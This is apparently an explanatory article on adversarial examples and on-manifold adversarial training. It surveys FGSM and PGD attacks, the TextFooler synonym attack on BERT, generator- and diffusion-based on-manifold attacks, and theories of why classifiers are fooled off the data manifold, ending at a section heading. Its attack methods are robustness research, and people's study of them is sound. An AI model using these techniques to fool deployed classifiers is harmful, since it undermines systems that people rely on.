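# Does restricting adversarial perturbations to the data manifold make robustness training transfer?

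## What are adversarial examples, adversarial training and the data manifold?

Adversarial training is a way of making machine-learning models more reliable. An algorithm alters the training inputs so that the model gets them wrong, and the model then trains on the altered inputs with their correct answers. The method was developed mainly for image classifiers and later applied to language models. It often lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs, and it often gives little protection against kinds of alteration that training did not include. To address these weaknesses, some researchers have proposed allowing only alterations that leave the input looking like real data. This means keeping the altered input on the data manifold, the thin region of the space of all possible inputs where real data lie. Latent adversarial training, which alters the numbers inside a language model instead of its input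 text, raises the similar question of whether the altered numbers should resemble those that real text produces.

### An altered photograph and an altered film review

An adversarial example is an input altered so that a model gets it wrong although the correct answer has not changed. In the best-known image case, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy took a photograph that Google's image classifier GoogLeNet labelled correctly. They moved its pixel values up or down by 0.007, about the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file records. People see no difference between the two pictures, but the classifier's answer changed from "panda" to "gibbon" (labels as given in the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*, 2019).

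The direction of each change did the damage. For every pixel value, Goodfellow and colleagues computed whether raising it would raise or lower the model's error, and then moved it by the same small amount in the harmful direction. They call this the fast gradient sign method:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the image, $y$ its correct label, $\theta$ the model's parameters, $\epsilon$ the size of the step, and $L$ the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse.

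Goodfellow and colleagues began their explanation of why such small steps are enough with a linear model, which multiplies each of its $n$ input values by a weight and adds up the results. If every value moves by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the total rises by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average absolute size of a weight. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so steps of 0.007 raise the total by about 1,050 times the average weight size. Random steps of the same size would mostly cancel out. Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow's group argued that designers keep them nearly linear because that makes them easier to train.

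Words can't be changed by tiny amounts as pixel values can, so Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, attacked text classifiers by replacing words with synonyms. Their program, TextFooler, first deletes each word in turn to measure how much it affects the classifier's prediction. Starting with the most influential word, it considers up to 50 near-synonyms, discards those with the wrong part of speech or too little similarity in meaning, and moves on to further words until the prediction changes. One negative review described characters "cast in impossibly contrived situations" and "totally estranged from reality". TextFooler changed "contrived situations" to "engineered circumstances" and "totally" to "fully", and the classifier then labelled the review positive.

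On short film reviews, the attack cut the accuracy of BERT, a widely used language model, from 86.0% to 11.5% while changing about one word in six. Jin and colleagues also asked people to label original reviews and versions altered to fool a different classifier. The labels matched for 92% of the reviews, so most of the altered reviews were genuine adversarial examples. In the other 8%, the word changes may have altered the sentiment, or the judges may have disagreed.

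### Limits on the size of a perturbation

An attacker with no limits could replace the panda with a photograph of a gibbon, and the classifier would be right to change its answer. Robustness research therefore fixes a threat model, the set of alterations that the attacker may make. For images this is usually a limit on the size of the perturbation $\delta$, the list of changes to the pixel values. Two measures of size dominate:

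$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \qquad\qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}$$

The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance between the two images. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour pictures with 3,072 values each, common limits are 8/255 in L-infinity and 0.5 in L2, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. The L-infinity limit lets an attacker change all 3,072 values at once, each by up to about 3% of its range. The L2 limit lets the attacker change one value by half its range, or every value by about 0.9% of its range.

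Both limits only roughly measure whether two images look the same to a person. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that an attacker who is allowed to change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image into a uniform grey square, which has no correct label.

### Training against the worst case

Mądry and colleagues also gave adversarial training its standard form, a minimum over a maximum:

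$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}} \Big[ \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \Big]$$

The inner part is the attack, which searches the threat model $S$ for the perturbation $\delta$ that maximizes the loss on an input $x$ with label $y$ from the data distribution $\mathcal{D}$. The outer part is the training, which adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to minimize the average of this worst-case loss. Ordinary training has the same form with $\delta$ fixed at zero.

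No one can try every perturbation in $S$, so the inner search is approximate. The usual tool is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats the fast gradient sign step with a correction after each one:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big)$$

The search starts from a random point within the limit around the original image. It takes a small step of size $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss, and then the projection $\Pi$ moves the result back to the nearest allowed point. Projection clips each pixel's change to the permitted range under an L-infinity limit, and shortens the whole perturbation to the permitted length under an L2 limit. Mądry and colleagues used 7 steps of 2/255 within a limit of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, and 40 steps of 0.01 within a limit of 0.3 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. After each search, training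 updates the model's parameters on the altered images, and the next search runs against the updated model.

The robustness gained from adversarial training depends heavily on how well the inner search finds damaging perturbations. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a digit classifier on random noise instead, and it still misclassified 86% to 90% of fast-gradient examples, while adversarial training reduced the error rate of a larger network of the same type to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained only on large fast-gradient perturbations learned to handle that narrow set but had no robustness to PGD. They also restarted PGD 100,000 times from random points around single images, and the final losses clustered tightly without outliers. This suggests that PGD comes close to the worst case and makes a much stronger gradient-based attack unlikely, but it does not rule out other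 attacks.

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs for which no allowed perturbation causes an error. An attack searches for such perturbations but can't prove that none exists, so a measured figure is an upper bound. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) make this point in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* and list an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network with 94.78% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy under the 8/255 limit. Mądry and colleagues' network kept 45.8% against a 20-step PGD attack. The most robust model catalogued in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) was published in 2024 and reaches 75.28% against a stronger set of attacks. That is real progress, but people have no comparable difficulty with these images.

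### The manifold hypothesis

A picture made of 3,072 randomly chosen values looks like coloured static, because photographs fill only a tiny part of the space of possible images. The manifold hypothesis, as stated in *Testing the Manifold Hypothesis* (Fefferman, Mitter and Narayanan, 2013), is that high-dimensional data tend to lie near a low-dimensional manifold. A manifold is a smooth, possibly curved surface with any number of dimensions; the surface of a globe is a two-dimensional manifold in three-dimensional space. One of the paper's examples is a set of pictures of an object under changing light and camera position. Each picture consists of thousands of numbers, but if only the camera's height, its angle and the brightness of the lamp vary, three numbers determine the picture, and the pictures form a three-dimensional manifold.

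The intrinsic dimension of a dataset is the number of independent directions in which the data vary locally. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (2021) estimates it at between 26 and 43 for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, each represented by 150,528 pixel values. Salvatore and colleagues estimate about 20 for single classes of CIFAR-10, whose images have 3,072 pixel values. Their method uses the distances between neighbouring data points and underestimates the dimension unless the sample is enormous, so 20 is better read as a lower bound. Even if the true dimension were several times higher, the manifold would still have far fewer dimensions than the space around it.

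It is harder to establish whether real images lie on a manifold in the strict sense. Fefferman and colleagues devised an algorithm that tests this hypothesis on samples. According to the survey *Manifold learning* (2023), such results are not yet practical because they depend on usually unknown properties of the manifold, such as its dimension and volume. Experimenters have to approximate the manifold, most often with a generative model trained to produce realistic images.

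### On-manifold adversarial examples, and when a "5" becomes a "6"

An on-manifold perturbation is one whose result is still a plausible piece of real data. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, gave the definition that later sections rely on. For an input $x$ with label $y$ and a classifier $f$, an on-manifold adversarial example is a perturbed version $\tilde{x}$ such that

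$$f(\tilde{x}) \neq y \quad \text{but} \quad p(y \mid \tilde{x}) > p(y' \mid \tilde{x}) \;\text{ for every other label } y'$$

where $p$ is the true data distribution. The classifier errs, while the original label remains the most probable one for the altered input. These probabilities make sense only where real data can occur, which is why the definition suits perturbations that stay on the manifold.

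Adding faint speckles to the blank background of a handwritten "5" leaves it a "5" but moves the image off the manifold, because real scans in such a data set have clean backgrounds. Thickening the stroke slightly also leaves it a "5", and the image stays on the manifold because people do write that way. If a classifier misreads the thickened digit, it has made a mistake it could also make on an ordinary test image. Gradually bending the lower curve of the "5" until it closes into a loop turns the digit into a "6", though every stage may be a digit that someone could have written. Once the digit has become a "6", a classifier that answers "6" is correct, and training it to answer "5" would teach it an error.

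The label condition excludes this last case. It matters more on the manifold than off it, because a path along the manifold can lead from one class to another through only plausible images. Stutz and colleagues therefore learned a separate generative model for each class, so that perturbing a "5" should produce only other versions of "5". When they used one generative model for all classes, perturbed images crossed class boundaries too often, and training on them gave slightly lower accuracy on new images than ordinary training.

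They illustrate the logic with a toy problem. Suppose inputs of one class always equal 0 and inputs of the other always equal $\epsilon$. A perturbation of size $\epsilon$ can then turn an input of the first class into one that belongs to the second class with probability 1. The altered input is therefore not an adversarial example, and it doesn't show that robust classification is impossible.

Text has the same difficulty. Jin and colleagues describe a task in which a model judges whether one sentence follows from another. For example, "a kid with red hat is running" implies that a kid is running. If an attack swaps "kid" for "girl" in the second sentence, the conclusion no longer follows, and the model is right to change its answer. The true distribution $p$ is unknown, so researchers replace it with a generative model, a similarity score or human judges, each of which lets some invalid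 examples through.

### Three kinds of transfer

Transfer means the effect of training on cases that were not part of it. Claims that on-manifold perturbations improve the transfer of robustness training can be about new clean data, other attacks, or natural failures, and the answer may differ for each.

**New clean data** are unaltered test inputs from the same source as the training data. Adversarial training can improve accuracy on them. Goodfellow and colleagues used it to reduce a network's error on MNIST digits from 0.94% to 0.84%. More often it lowers that accuracy, for reasons covered in a later section. Bunzel compared robust models with ordinarily trained ones of the same or a closely related architecture and found that the robust models were on average 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points less accurate on clean data, depending on the data set and the threat model. Because new clean data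 lie on the manifold, adversarial training restricted to the manifold has the most obvious chance of helping with them.

**Other attacks** are deliberate alterations outside the threat model used in training. Some protection can carry over. Mądry and colleagues' digit classifier, trained under an L-infinity limit, also kept good accuracy against L2 PGD attacks. But Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved that in a simple statistical setting, robustness to one type of perturbation must reduce robustness to another. When they trained digit classifiers against three norms at once, robust accuracy was only about 50%. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) reports tests of 32 attacks of five types on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, in which training against one type sometimes made a model weaker against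 another. Even a model robust to several threat models together remains vulnerable to imperceptible changes that belong to none of them, according to *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020). An attacker free to leave the manifold can choose inputs unlike anything in on-manifold training, so success on clean data would not show that such training protects against other attacks.

**Natural failures** are errors on real inputs that no attacker has altered, such as photographs taken in unfamiliar conditions. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) found that methods effective against artificial perturbations brought little or no consistent improvement on real changes in the data. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (2022) found that its 20 adversarially trained ImageNet models lost a larger share of their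 accuracy than ordinary models did on ObjectNet, a test set of everyday objects in unusual positions and settings. Their lower clean accuracy does not explain this larger proportional loss. The effect appeared only where the new pictures broke accidental associations, such as the one between an object and its usual background.

Staying on the manifold may not prevent such failures. A photograph of a chair lying on its side is real data, but a manifold estimated from pictures of upright chairs may not include it, in which case perturbations confined to that estimate would never produce it.

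## How is a perturbation kept on the manifold?

Since the exact manifold of real photographs is unknown, experimenters approximate it with a generative model, a list of harmless transformations, or directions of variation measured in the training images. Each approximation leaves out some real images and includes some unrealistic ones, and both errors can bias an experiment.

### Searching over a latent code

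The most common method alters an image's latent code, the short list of numbers from which a generative model produces the image. Stutz and colleagues used a pair of networks: an encoder, which turns an image $x$ into a code $z = \mathrm{enc}(x)$, and a decoder, which turns a code back into an image. The attack looks for the change $\zeta$ to the code that most raises the classifier's loss on the decoded image:

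$$\max_{\|\zeta\|_\infty \le \eta} L\big(f(\mathrm{dec}(z+\zeta)),\, y\big)$$

The search works much like PGD, but it changes the numbers in the code instead of the pixels, within the limit $\eta$. In Stutz's experiments, a code had 10 numbers, and the attack could change each by at most 0.3. The resulting changes are easy to describe, such as the loss of a handwritten "8"'s tail or a pullover's collar.

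The decoder limits how realistic the decoded image can be. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, Stutz and colleagues found most of their on-manifold examples unrealistic. *Robustness and Generalization via Generative Adversarial Training* (Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) used a much stronger generator, StyleGAN. Its "style" variables control features such as camera viewpoint, furniture and colour in pictures of bedrooms, while its "noise" variables control fine detail. The attack usually needed 2 to 10 small steps in these variables to fool the classifier. People shown the results kept the original label for 98.7% of the style-based examples and 99.7% of the noise-based ones. They judged 70.8% and 74.3%, respectively, to be real photographs, less than 4% below the figure for unaltered StyleGAN images. The generator therefore accounted for most of the missing realism.

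Label changes are harder to rule out. Stutz and colleagues trained a separate generator for each class, and Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*, gave their generators the label as an extra input. Both methods assume that a generator for "7" produces only sevens. But some handwritten sevens are indistinguishable from ones, so the two classes overlap, and a search for images that the classifier gets wrong will tend to move toward that overlap.

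The limit on the code causes a different problem, because a change of 0.1 in a code has no fixed equivalent in pixels. Xiao and colleagues paired a pixel limit of 8/255 with a code limit of 0.1 on CIFAR-10, and a pixel limit of 0.3 with a code limit of 1 on MNIST. They chose the code limits by looking at the quality of the generated images. An ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 classifier kept 5.39% accuracy under the pixel attack and 3.41% under the code attack. On MNIST the pixel attack was stronger, leaving 3.92% accuracy compared with 10.74% under the code attack. Xiao and colleagues conclude that on-manifold attacks are more powerful, but a different code limit could change the ranking. They also acknowledge that the decoded image can lie far from the original in pixels. *Metrics and methods for robustness evaluation of neural networks with generative models* (2020) tries to give the code limit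 an independent meaning by tying it to a model of natural noise in the code. This makes a particular limit easier to justify but doesn't convert it into pixels.

### Rotation, shear and other known transformations

Where experimenters already know some changes that leave the label alone, they can do without a learned generator. Stutz and colleagues let the attacker choose six numbers $t$ that shift, shear, scale and rotate the image:

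$$\max_{\|t\|_\infty \le \eta,\; t \in \mathbb{R}^6} L\big(f(T(x;t)),\, y\big)$$

Here $T(x;t)$ is the transformed image. The FONTS data set was built to test this idea on a known manifold. It contains the letters "A" to "J" in 1,000 typefaces, each randomly shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated by up to 90 degrees. Because these same operations produced the data, any transformation within the chosen ranges yields an image that the data set could have contained.

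In other cases, the experimenter has to judge which transformations occur in real data, and how large they are. A "6" rotated by 180 degrees becomes a "9". A street scene turned on its side keeps its label, but few people take such photographs. The method also misses any kind of variation that isn't on the list. For example, adjusting six numbers can tilt a handwritten digit but can't give it a different writer's style.

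### Projecting an altered image back

Projection starts from an image that may have left the manifold and finds the nearest point on it. With a decoder, this means searching for the code whose image best matches the altered image $\tilde{x}$:

$$\pi(\tilde{x}) = \mathrm{dec}(\tilde{z}), \qquad \tilde{z} = \arg\min_z \|\mathrm{dec}(z) - \tilde{x}\|_2^2$$

The remaining distance, $\|\tilde{x} - \pi(\tilde{x})\|_2$, is the projection error. Experimenters use it to measure how far an image lies from the manifold, but a large error can also mean that the decoder reproduces that kind of image badly.

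Projection can turn a pixel attack into an on-manifold one, but it may undo the attack. When Stutz and colleagues projected ordinary adversarial examples on FONTS, they nearly always got the original image back. Perturbing the latent code directly avoids this problem.

For EMNIST, a larger relative of MNIST, Stutz and colleagues also tried a projection without a generator. They took the 50 training images nearest to the altered one and treated the directions from the original image to these neighbours as spanning a flat patch of the manifold. They then used least squares to find the part of the perturbation that lies within the patch. This is a crude measure. The images have 784 dimensions, so a random perturbation would have on average only 50/784, or about 6%, of its squared length within such a patch, and its projection error would be about 97% of its full length. A large error is therefore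 hard to interpret without the error for images known to be realistic, which they measured using their on-manifold examples.

Xiao and colleagues used principal components, the directions in which the training images of one class vary most. They collected these directions as the rows of a matrix $A_y$ and allowed only perturbations built from them:

$$\max_{\|\Delta z\|_2 \le \epsilon} L\big(f(x + A_y^\top \Delta z),\, y\big)$$

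The directions are perpendicular and have length one, so $\epsilon$ also limits the L2 size of the change in pixels. This makes the attack directly comparable with an ordinary L2 attack, unlike the code search. But the restriction is loose. Xiao and colleagues allowed between 500 and 3,000 of the 3,072 possible directions on CIFAR-10, while Salvatore's group estimated an intrinsic dimension of about 20 for a single class. The allowed region is also flat, while a manifold may curve, so moving far enough along these directions can produce an unrealistic blend.

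Some recent work uses the word "manifold" more loosely still. Liu, Guo and Gao (2026), in *Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds*, define a "manifold anchoring projector", which chooses an image $u$ within the pixel limit $\Omega$ around the original:

$$\arg\min_{u \in x + \Omega} \; \Psi(u, \tilde{x}) + R_M(u)$$

The first term keeps $u$ close to the altered image, and the second penalizes distance from the manifold. Liu and colleagues often replace this calculation with resizing the image or storing its colours with fewer bits. These operations remove fine noise, which may well serve the purpose of their work, helping an attack built on one model to fool another. But they don't place an image on the manifold, since a picture of static is still static after resizing. Liu and colleagues describe such operators as approximations, and say diffusion models are stronger but require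 more computation.

### Diffusion models

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. It generates a picture by starting from pure noise and cleaning it up in many small steps. At each step it estimates the score, $s(x,\sigma) = \nabla_x \log p_\sigma(x)$, the direction in which a noisy image becomes more probable when the data carry noise of size $\sigma$. The score has a direct connection to projection. *Landing with the Score* (2025) contains a proof that, for data lying exactly on a suitable manifold and images close enough to it,

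$$x + \sigma^2 s(x, \sigma) \;\to\; \pi(x) \quad \text{as } \sigma \to 0$$

A perfectly trained diffusion model would therefore give the nearest point on the manifold. It could also give the local directions of variation that class-wide principal components only approximate. *GeoEdit* (2026), an image-editing method, finds such directions by generating many slight variants of one image and computing their principal components. Real diffusion models only estimate the score, so both the nearest point and the directions reflect the manifold as the model has learned it.

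Most attacks use diffusion models in one of two ways. DiffAttack, as the survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) describes it, runs the denoising process in reverse to find the noisy latent code from which the model would regenerate a given image. It then adjusts that code to raise the classifier's loss, with an extra term that preserves the image's layout. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) alters only the code of the autoencoder that such models use to compress images. This takes less computation, but a decoder built for compression probably restricts the image less than the full denoising process does.

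The other approach steers the denoising itself. In AdvDiff, whose equations Collins, French and colleagues (2025), in *NatADiff*, set out, each step follows the sum of two directions:

$$\nabla_{x_t} \log \bar{p}(x_t \mid y) \; + \; s\, \nabla_{x_t} \log p(\tilde{y} \mid x_t)$$

The first leads towards realistic images of the true class $y$, and the second towards images that the classifier under attack misclassifies as $\tilde{y}$, where $s$ sets the strength of the second. *ScoreAdv* (2025) similarly uses the classifier to steer each step.

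This kind of steering can produce images that are just off the manifold. Collins and colleagues compared images generated with and without the classifier's gradient and found that they differed only by a faint, ordinary adversarial perturbation. Their explanation is that the diffusion model pulls towards real images while the gradient pulls towards the nearest wrong answer, and the easiest compromise is an ordinary adversarial image very close to a realistic one.

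Collins and colleagues' own method, NatADiff, weakens such perturbations by averaging the classifier's output over several transformed copies of the image. It also steers towards a text prompt that names both classes, such as "banana and burger". When the wrong class was chosen for its similarity to the true one, images made against one classifier fooled nine classifiers 68.2% of the time on average, compared with 45.7% for AdvDiff. But a picture with enough banana in it may be correctly labelled "banana", and the success rate counts any label other than the intended one as a classifier error. They also report that visible flaws inflated the success rate of attacks that targeted randomly chosen wrong classes on a large transformer model.

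People are not easily convinced by such images. Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, asked 346 participants to rate real and altered pictures from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). Each participant saw 50 real pictures and 50 successful examples from one of six attacks, three of which used diffusion models:

| Attack | Share of images that fooled the classifier | Mean rating, altered | Mean rating, real |
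|---|---|---|---|
| DiffAttack | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 |
| ACA | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 |
| AdvPP | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 |

None of the attacks produced images that came close to passing as real. ACA searches along a low-dimensional manifold inside a diffusion model, but Fazlija and colleagues report that its outputs only vaguely resembled the original images. The attacks targeted an adversarially trained classifier, which may have required larger changes than an ordinary classifier would. The ratings covered only realism, so they don't show how often the correct label changed.

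### An image generator that also computes the label

In *When adversarial examples are excusable*, Kindermans and Staats (2022) avoided both generator error and uncertain labels by inventing a task. Their Squiggles data set contains 60-by-60-pixel drawings of curves, and the classifier must detect whether a curve crosses itself. In the version they analysed most closely, a code of 1,200 numbers sets the shapes of 300 sine waves, whose sum gives 100 points along a curve. One routine draws the points as an image, and another checks whether the line through them crosses itself. The path from code to image is differentiable, so an attack can use gradients to change the code. Every resulting image comes from the true generator, and the program can recompute the correct label after each attack.

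A standard image network trained on 66 million different drawings reached 98.75% accuracy on new ones. Attacking the code under nine L2 limits, from 0.01875 to 4.8, reduced accuracy only to 94.8% at worst, at a limit of 0.075. Larger limits did less harm because the attack more often changed the true label and sometimes produced an easier drawing. A barely visible pixel attack reduced accuracy to 12.86%.

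The code limit of 0.075 and the pixel limit of 0.15 are again in different units, but the comparison is much more convincing than a single pair of limits would be, because the on-manifold attack did far less damage than the pixel attack at every setting tested across a wide range of code limits. Gradient search may not work as well through the curve generator as it does on pixels, in which case the attack may have missed some on-manifold errors.

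Kindermans and Staats write that the drawings misclassified after the code attack "appear ambiguous to humans". This was their own impression; they did not ask a panel of people to label the drawings. They supported it by measuring how far each code had to move before the true label changed. That distance was at most 0.01875 for 6% of ordinary test drawings and 53% of those the network misclassified without any attack. The errors from the on-manifold attack fell between these two groups. Most were close to the true boundary, such as a curve that barely crosses itself, but a few lay well away from it, so ambiguity does not explain them.

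They also added random noise to the training images, which brought the pixel perturbations closer to the training data. Accuracy under the same pixel attack rose from 12.86% to 92.84%. They do not expect this to keep working indefinitely as images get larger, because the volume around the manifold grows rapidly with the number of pixels. With drawings twice as wide and high, and a perturbation of equal strength per pixel, accuracy was 88.52%.

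### What a study must show

Fazlija and colleagues offer a testable definition. People must give the altered image the same label as the original, the classifier must give it a different one, and people's average realism ratings for altered and real images must differ by no more than a set tolerance (0.2 points in their study). Automatic quality scores are a poor substitute for these ratings. When they combined several such scores, the attack with the best combined score was the one people rated least realistic.

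These conditions are necessary but not sufficient for calling a perturbation "on-manifold". An imperceptible pixel perturbation can satisfy all three, although it is the standard example of an off-manifold change. A study therefore also needs evidence about the manifold itself, either from a generator known to produce the data or from projection errors no larger than those of unaltered test images. If the study uses a learned generator, it should check that the classifier labels the decoded image correctly before the attack changes the code; otherwise the generator may have caused the error. It should also report results for a range of limits on the code change, with the resulting pixel distances.

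Synthetic data sets such as FONTS and Squiggles can meet these demands because their makers wrote the generator. For photographs, "on-manifold" usually means that a particular generative model can produce the image. If a search of those images finds none that fool the classifier, the reason may be the model's narrow range rather than the classifier's robustness.

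## Why are models easier to fool off the manifold?

An ordinary attack may change any pixel, and the resulting image is nearly always off the manifold. Researchers disagree about whether this is why the attack succeeds. The answer matters because on-manifold training can only correct weaknesses that show up on plausible images.

### Attacks leave at nearly a right angle

For adversarial examples made under an L-infinity limit of 0.3, Stutz and colleagues found that the projection error was about equal to the size of the perturbation, on both FONTS and EMNIST:

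$$\|\tilde{x} - \pi(\tilde{x})\|_2 \approx \|\delta\|_2$$

If a perturbation ran partly along the manifold, the nearest manifold point would move with it, and the distance from the perturbed input to the manifold would be shorter than the perturbation. When the two lengths are nearly equal, the perturbation is almost perpendicular to the manifold.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because random perturbations also have large projection errors. On FONTS, where the projection could adjust only six numbers, the error for a random direction would be about 99.6% of the perturbation's size. The measurement rules out attacks that work mainly by moving along the manifold, but attacks in directions unrelated to the manifold would give the same result.

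Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Supplementary Material for Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, give a reason to expect adversarial perturbations to be at right angles to the manifold. A well-trained classifier has a low loss at all nearby points on the manifold. If the loss is constant there, its gradient has no component along the manifold, so an attack that follows the gradient must leave the manifold. This explains the direction of the attack but not why such a small step is enough to fool the classifier, since the loss could be almost as flat off the manifold as along it.

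### A linear classifier with 10,000 unused inputs

A small example supplies a possible reason. Let each input have one useful coordinate $x_1$, equal to +1 for one class and −1 for the other, and 10,000 further coordinates $z_i$ that are always zero, like the blank margin around a scanned digit. The manifold is the line along the useful coordinate. The classifier answers according to the sign of its score:

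$$s = w x_1 + \sum_{i=1}^{10{,}000} u_i z_i$$

With label $y = \pm 1$ and a loss $\ell(ys)$ that falls as the score becomes more correct, ordinary training adjusts each unused weight in proportion to

$$\frac{\partial \ell(ys)}{\partial u_i} = \ell'(ys)\, y\, z_i = 0$$

The unused weights therefore keep the random values they started with. Suppose these have a standard deviation of 0.01, and the useful weight $w$ is 1, so that an input with $x_1 = 1$ scores 1. For normally distributed weights the average absolute size is about 0.008. An attacker who may change every coordinate by up to $\epsilon$ can lower the score by

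$$\epsilon \Big(|w| + \sum_i |u_i|\Big) \approx \epsilon\,(1 + 80) = 81\,\epsilon$$

The score reaches zero at $\epsilon \approx 0.012$. An attacker confined to the manifold has to change $x_1$ by 1, about 80 times as much. The smaller perturbation is nearly perpendicular to the manifold, with only one part in 10,001 of its squared length along it.

The advantage of attacking off the manifold depends on how one measures the perturbation's size. The unused weights have a combined length of $0.01 \times \sqrt{10{,}000} = 1$, the same as the useful weight. Under an L2 limit, an attack on the unused coordinates alone therefore needs a size of 1, as does an attack along the manifold. The best L2 attack combines the two equally and needs a size of about 0.71.

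On-manifold adversarial training can move $x_1$ but has to keep every $z_i$ at zero. The gradient for the unused weights is still zero, so they stay as they were however long training lasts. Norm-bounded training, which allows any perturbation up to a size limit, acts on them directly. For a linear classifier the worst perturbation is known exactly, and the loss and its gradient become

$$\ell(m), \quad m = ys - \epsilon\Big(|w| + \sum_i |u_i|\Big), \qquad \frac{\partial \ell(m)}{\partial u_i} = \epsilon\,|\ell'(m)|\,\mathrm{sign}(u_i)$$

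Each update moves every unused weight towards zero by the same amount. With the common logistic loss, $\epsilon = 0.1$ and a learning rate of 0.1, the first update moves each unused weight by about 0.01 (one standard deviation) and raises the useful weight by 0.09.

### When the gap in dimension itself does the damage

Leftover starting weights matter less as training goes on, because the useful weight keeps growing while the others don't change. Once the useful weight reaches 10, the attacker needs an $\epsilon$ of about 0.11. *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (Haldar, Xing and Song, 2024) makes this point about an earlier theory based on leftover weights. In the paper's simulations, smaller starting weights or weight decay, which shrinks all weights a little at every update, made networks only slightly more robust.

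They propose a cause that survives complete training. In their model the data form clusters with $d$ intrinsic dimensions inside a space of $D$ dimensions, and each cluster has its own small random offset in all $D$. The offset is the same for every point in a cluster. Training builds a network's weights out of the training examples, so the offsets enter the weights too. On ordinary inputs they act like a constant added to each neuron's input, but an attacker can change their contribution. For a two-layer network, Haldar and colleagues proved that an off-manifold perturbation of L-infinity size

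$$\|z_\perp\|_\infty = O\!\left(\frac{d\,\sqrt{2\log(2g)}}{c\,g\,\tau}\right), \qquad g = D - d$$

is enough to change the answer with high probability. Here $\tau$ is the typical offset per coordinate and $c$ the share of clusters that belong to the rarer class. The required size goes to zero as the gap $g$ grows, while the corresponding bound along the manifold does not. In L2 the off-manifold size levels off at a value comparable with the on-manifold one or somewhat larger, much as in the linear example.

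If the theory is right, adding pixels that carry no information should make a classifier easier to fool without making it less accurate. Haldar and colleagues put grey borders around MNIST digits and found that smaller attacks then fooled the classifier. They also trained networks to tell dogs from churches at three resolutions. The number of input values rose from 12,288 to 307,200, while one estimate of the intrinsic dimension stayed between 21 and 23. All the networks reached about 99% clean accuracy, but those trained on larger pictures were less robust. That comparison used a fixed L-infinity limit, which permits a larger total change when there are more pixels. The border test is more convincing because the L2 size of the attack needed also fell before levelling off.

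In this theory, norm-bounded adversarial training closes the gap because the perturbed images spread out in all $D$ dimensions. Haldar and colleagues add that covering so many dimensions takes many more examples, which fits the method's high resource requirements.

### Slow learning in directions with little variation

Removing redundant dimensions by compressing inputs to their principal components has not made classifiers robust, as Haldar, Xing and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability*. This suggests that redundant dimensions are not the whole explanation. Their revised account, *Adversarial Vulnerability from On-Manifold Inseparability and Poor Off-Manifold Convergence* (2026), redefines on-manifold directions as those in which the data vary a lot, and off-manifold directions as those in which the data vary little, though these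 may still carry useful information.

Their example is a classifier that separates birds from insects. Wing length varies widely and settles most cases, but the largest insects have longer wings than the smallest hummingbirds. Having a beak settles the rest. A robust classifier would use both features, and gradient descent learns the beak slowly. It has to keep its steps small enough for the direction with the steepest loss, which is the one with the most variation, and such steps make little progress elsewhere. For logistic regression and two-layer linear networks, the number of steps needed in the off-manifold direction grows at least in proportion to

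$$\left(\frac{\sigma_\parallel}{\sigma_\perp}\right)^2$$

where $\sigma_\parallel$ and $\sigma_\perp$ are the standard deviations on and off the manifold. If the data spread ten times as far along the manifold as across it, the off-manifold weights need on the order of 100 times as many steps. By then the loss may have been close to zero for a long time.

This is the only explanation here that implies ordinary training on unaltered images will eventually produce a robust network. In the 2024 experiments, the training loss was near zero after about 10 epochs, or passes through the data, but measured robustness kept rising for hundreds more. After 4,000 epochs on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy at 8/255 reached about 60%, compared with the 0% that ordinary training usually gives. An optimizer that adapts its steps to the curvature of the loss sped up the gains on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of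 small pictures of clothing. Networks with batch normalization, a standard layer that rescales activations, showed no such gains.

The 60% figure is questionable because it rests on PGD alone. A network trained for thousands of epochs may have a loss so close to zero that its gradient gives the attack little guidance. Stutz and colleagues mention this weakness when they describe an alternative attack by Carlini and Wagner, which uses the network's scores before they are converted to probabilities. Some of the apparent robustness may therefore come from PGD failing to find adversarial examples that exist.

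### How much a classifier accepts as a cat

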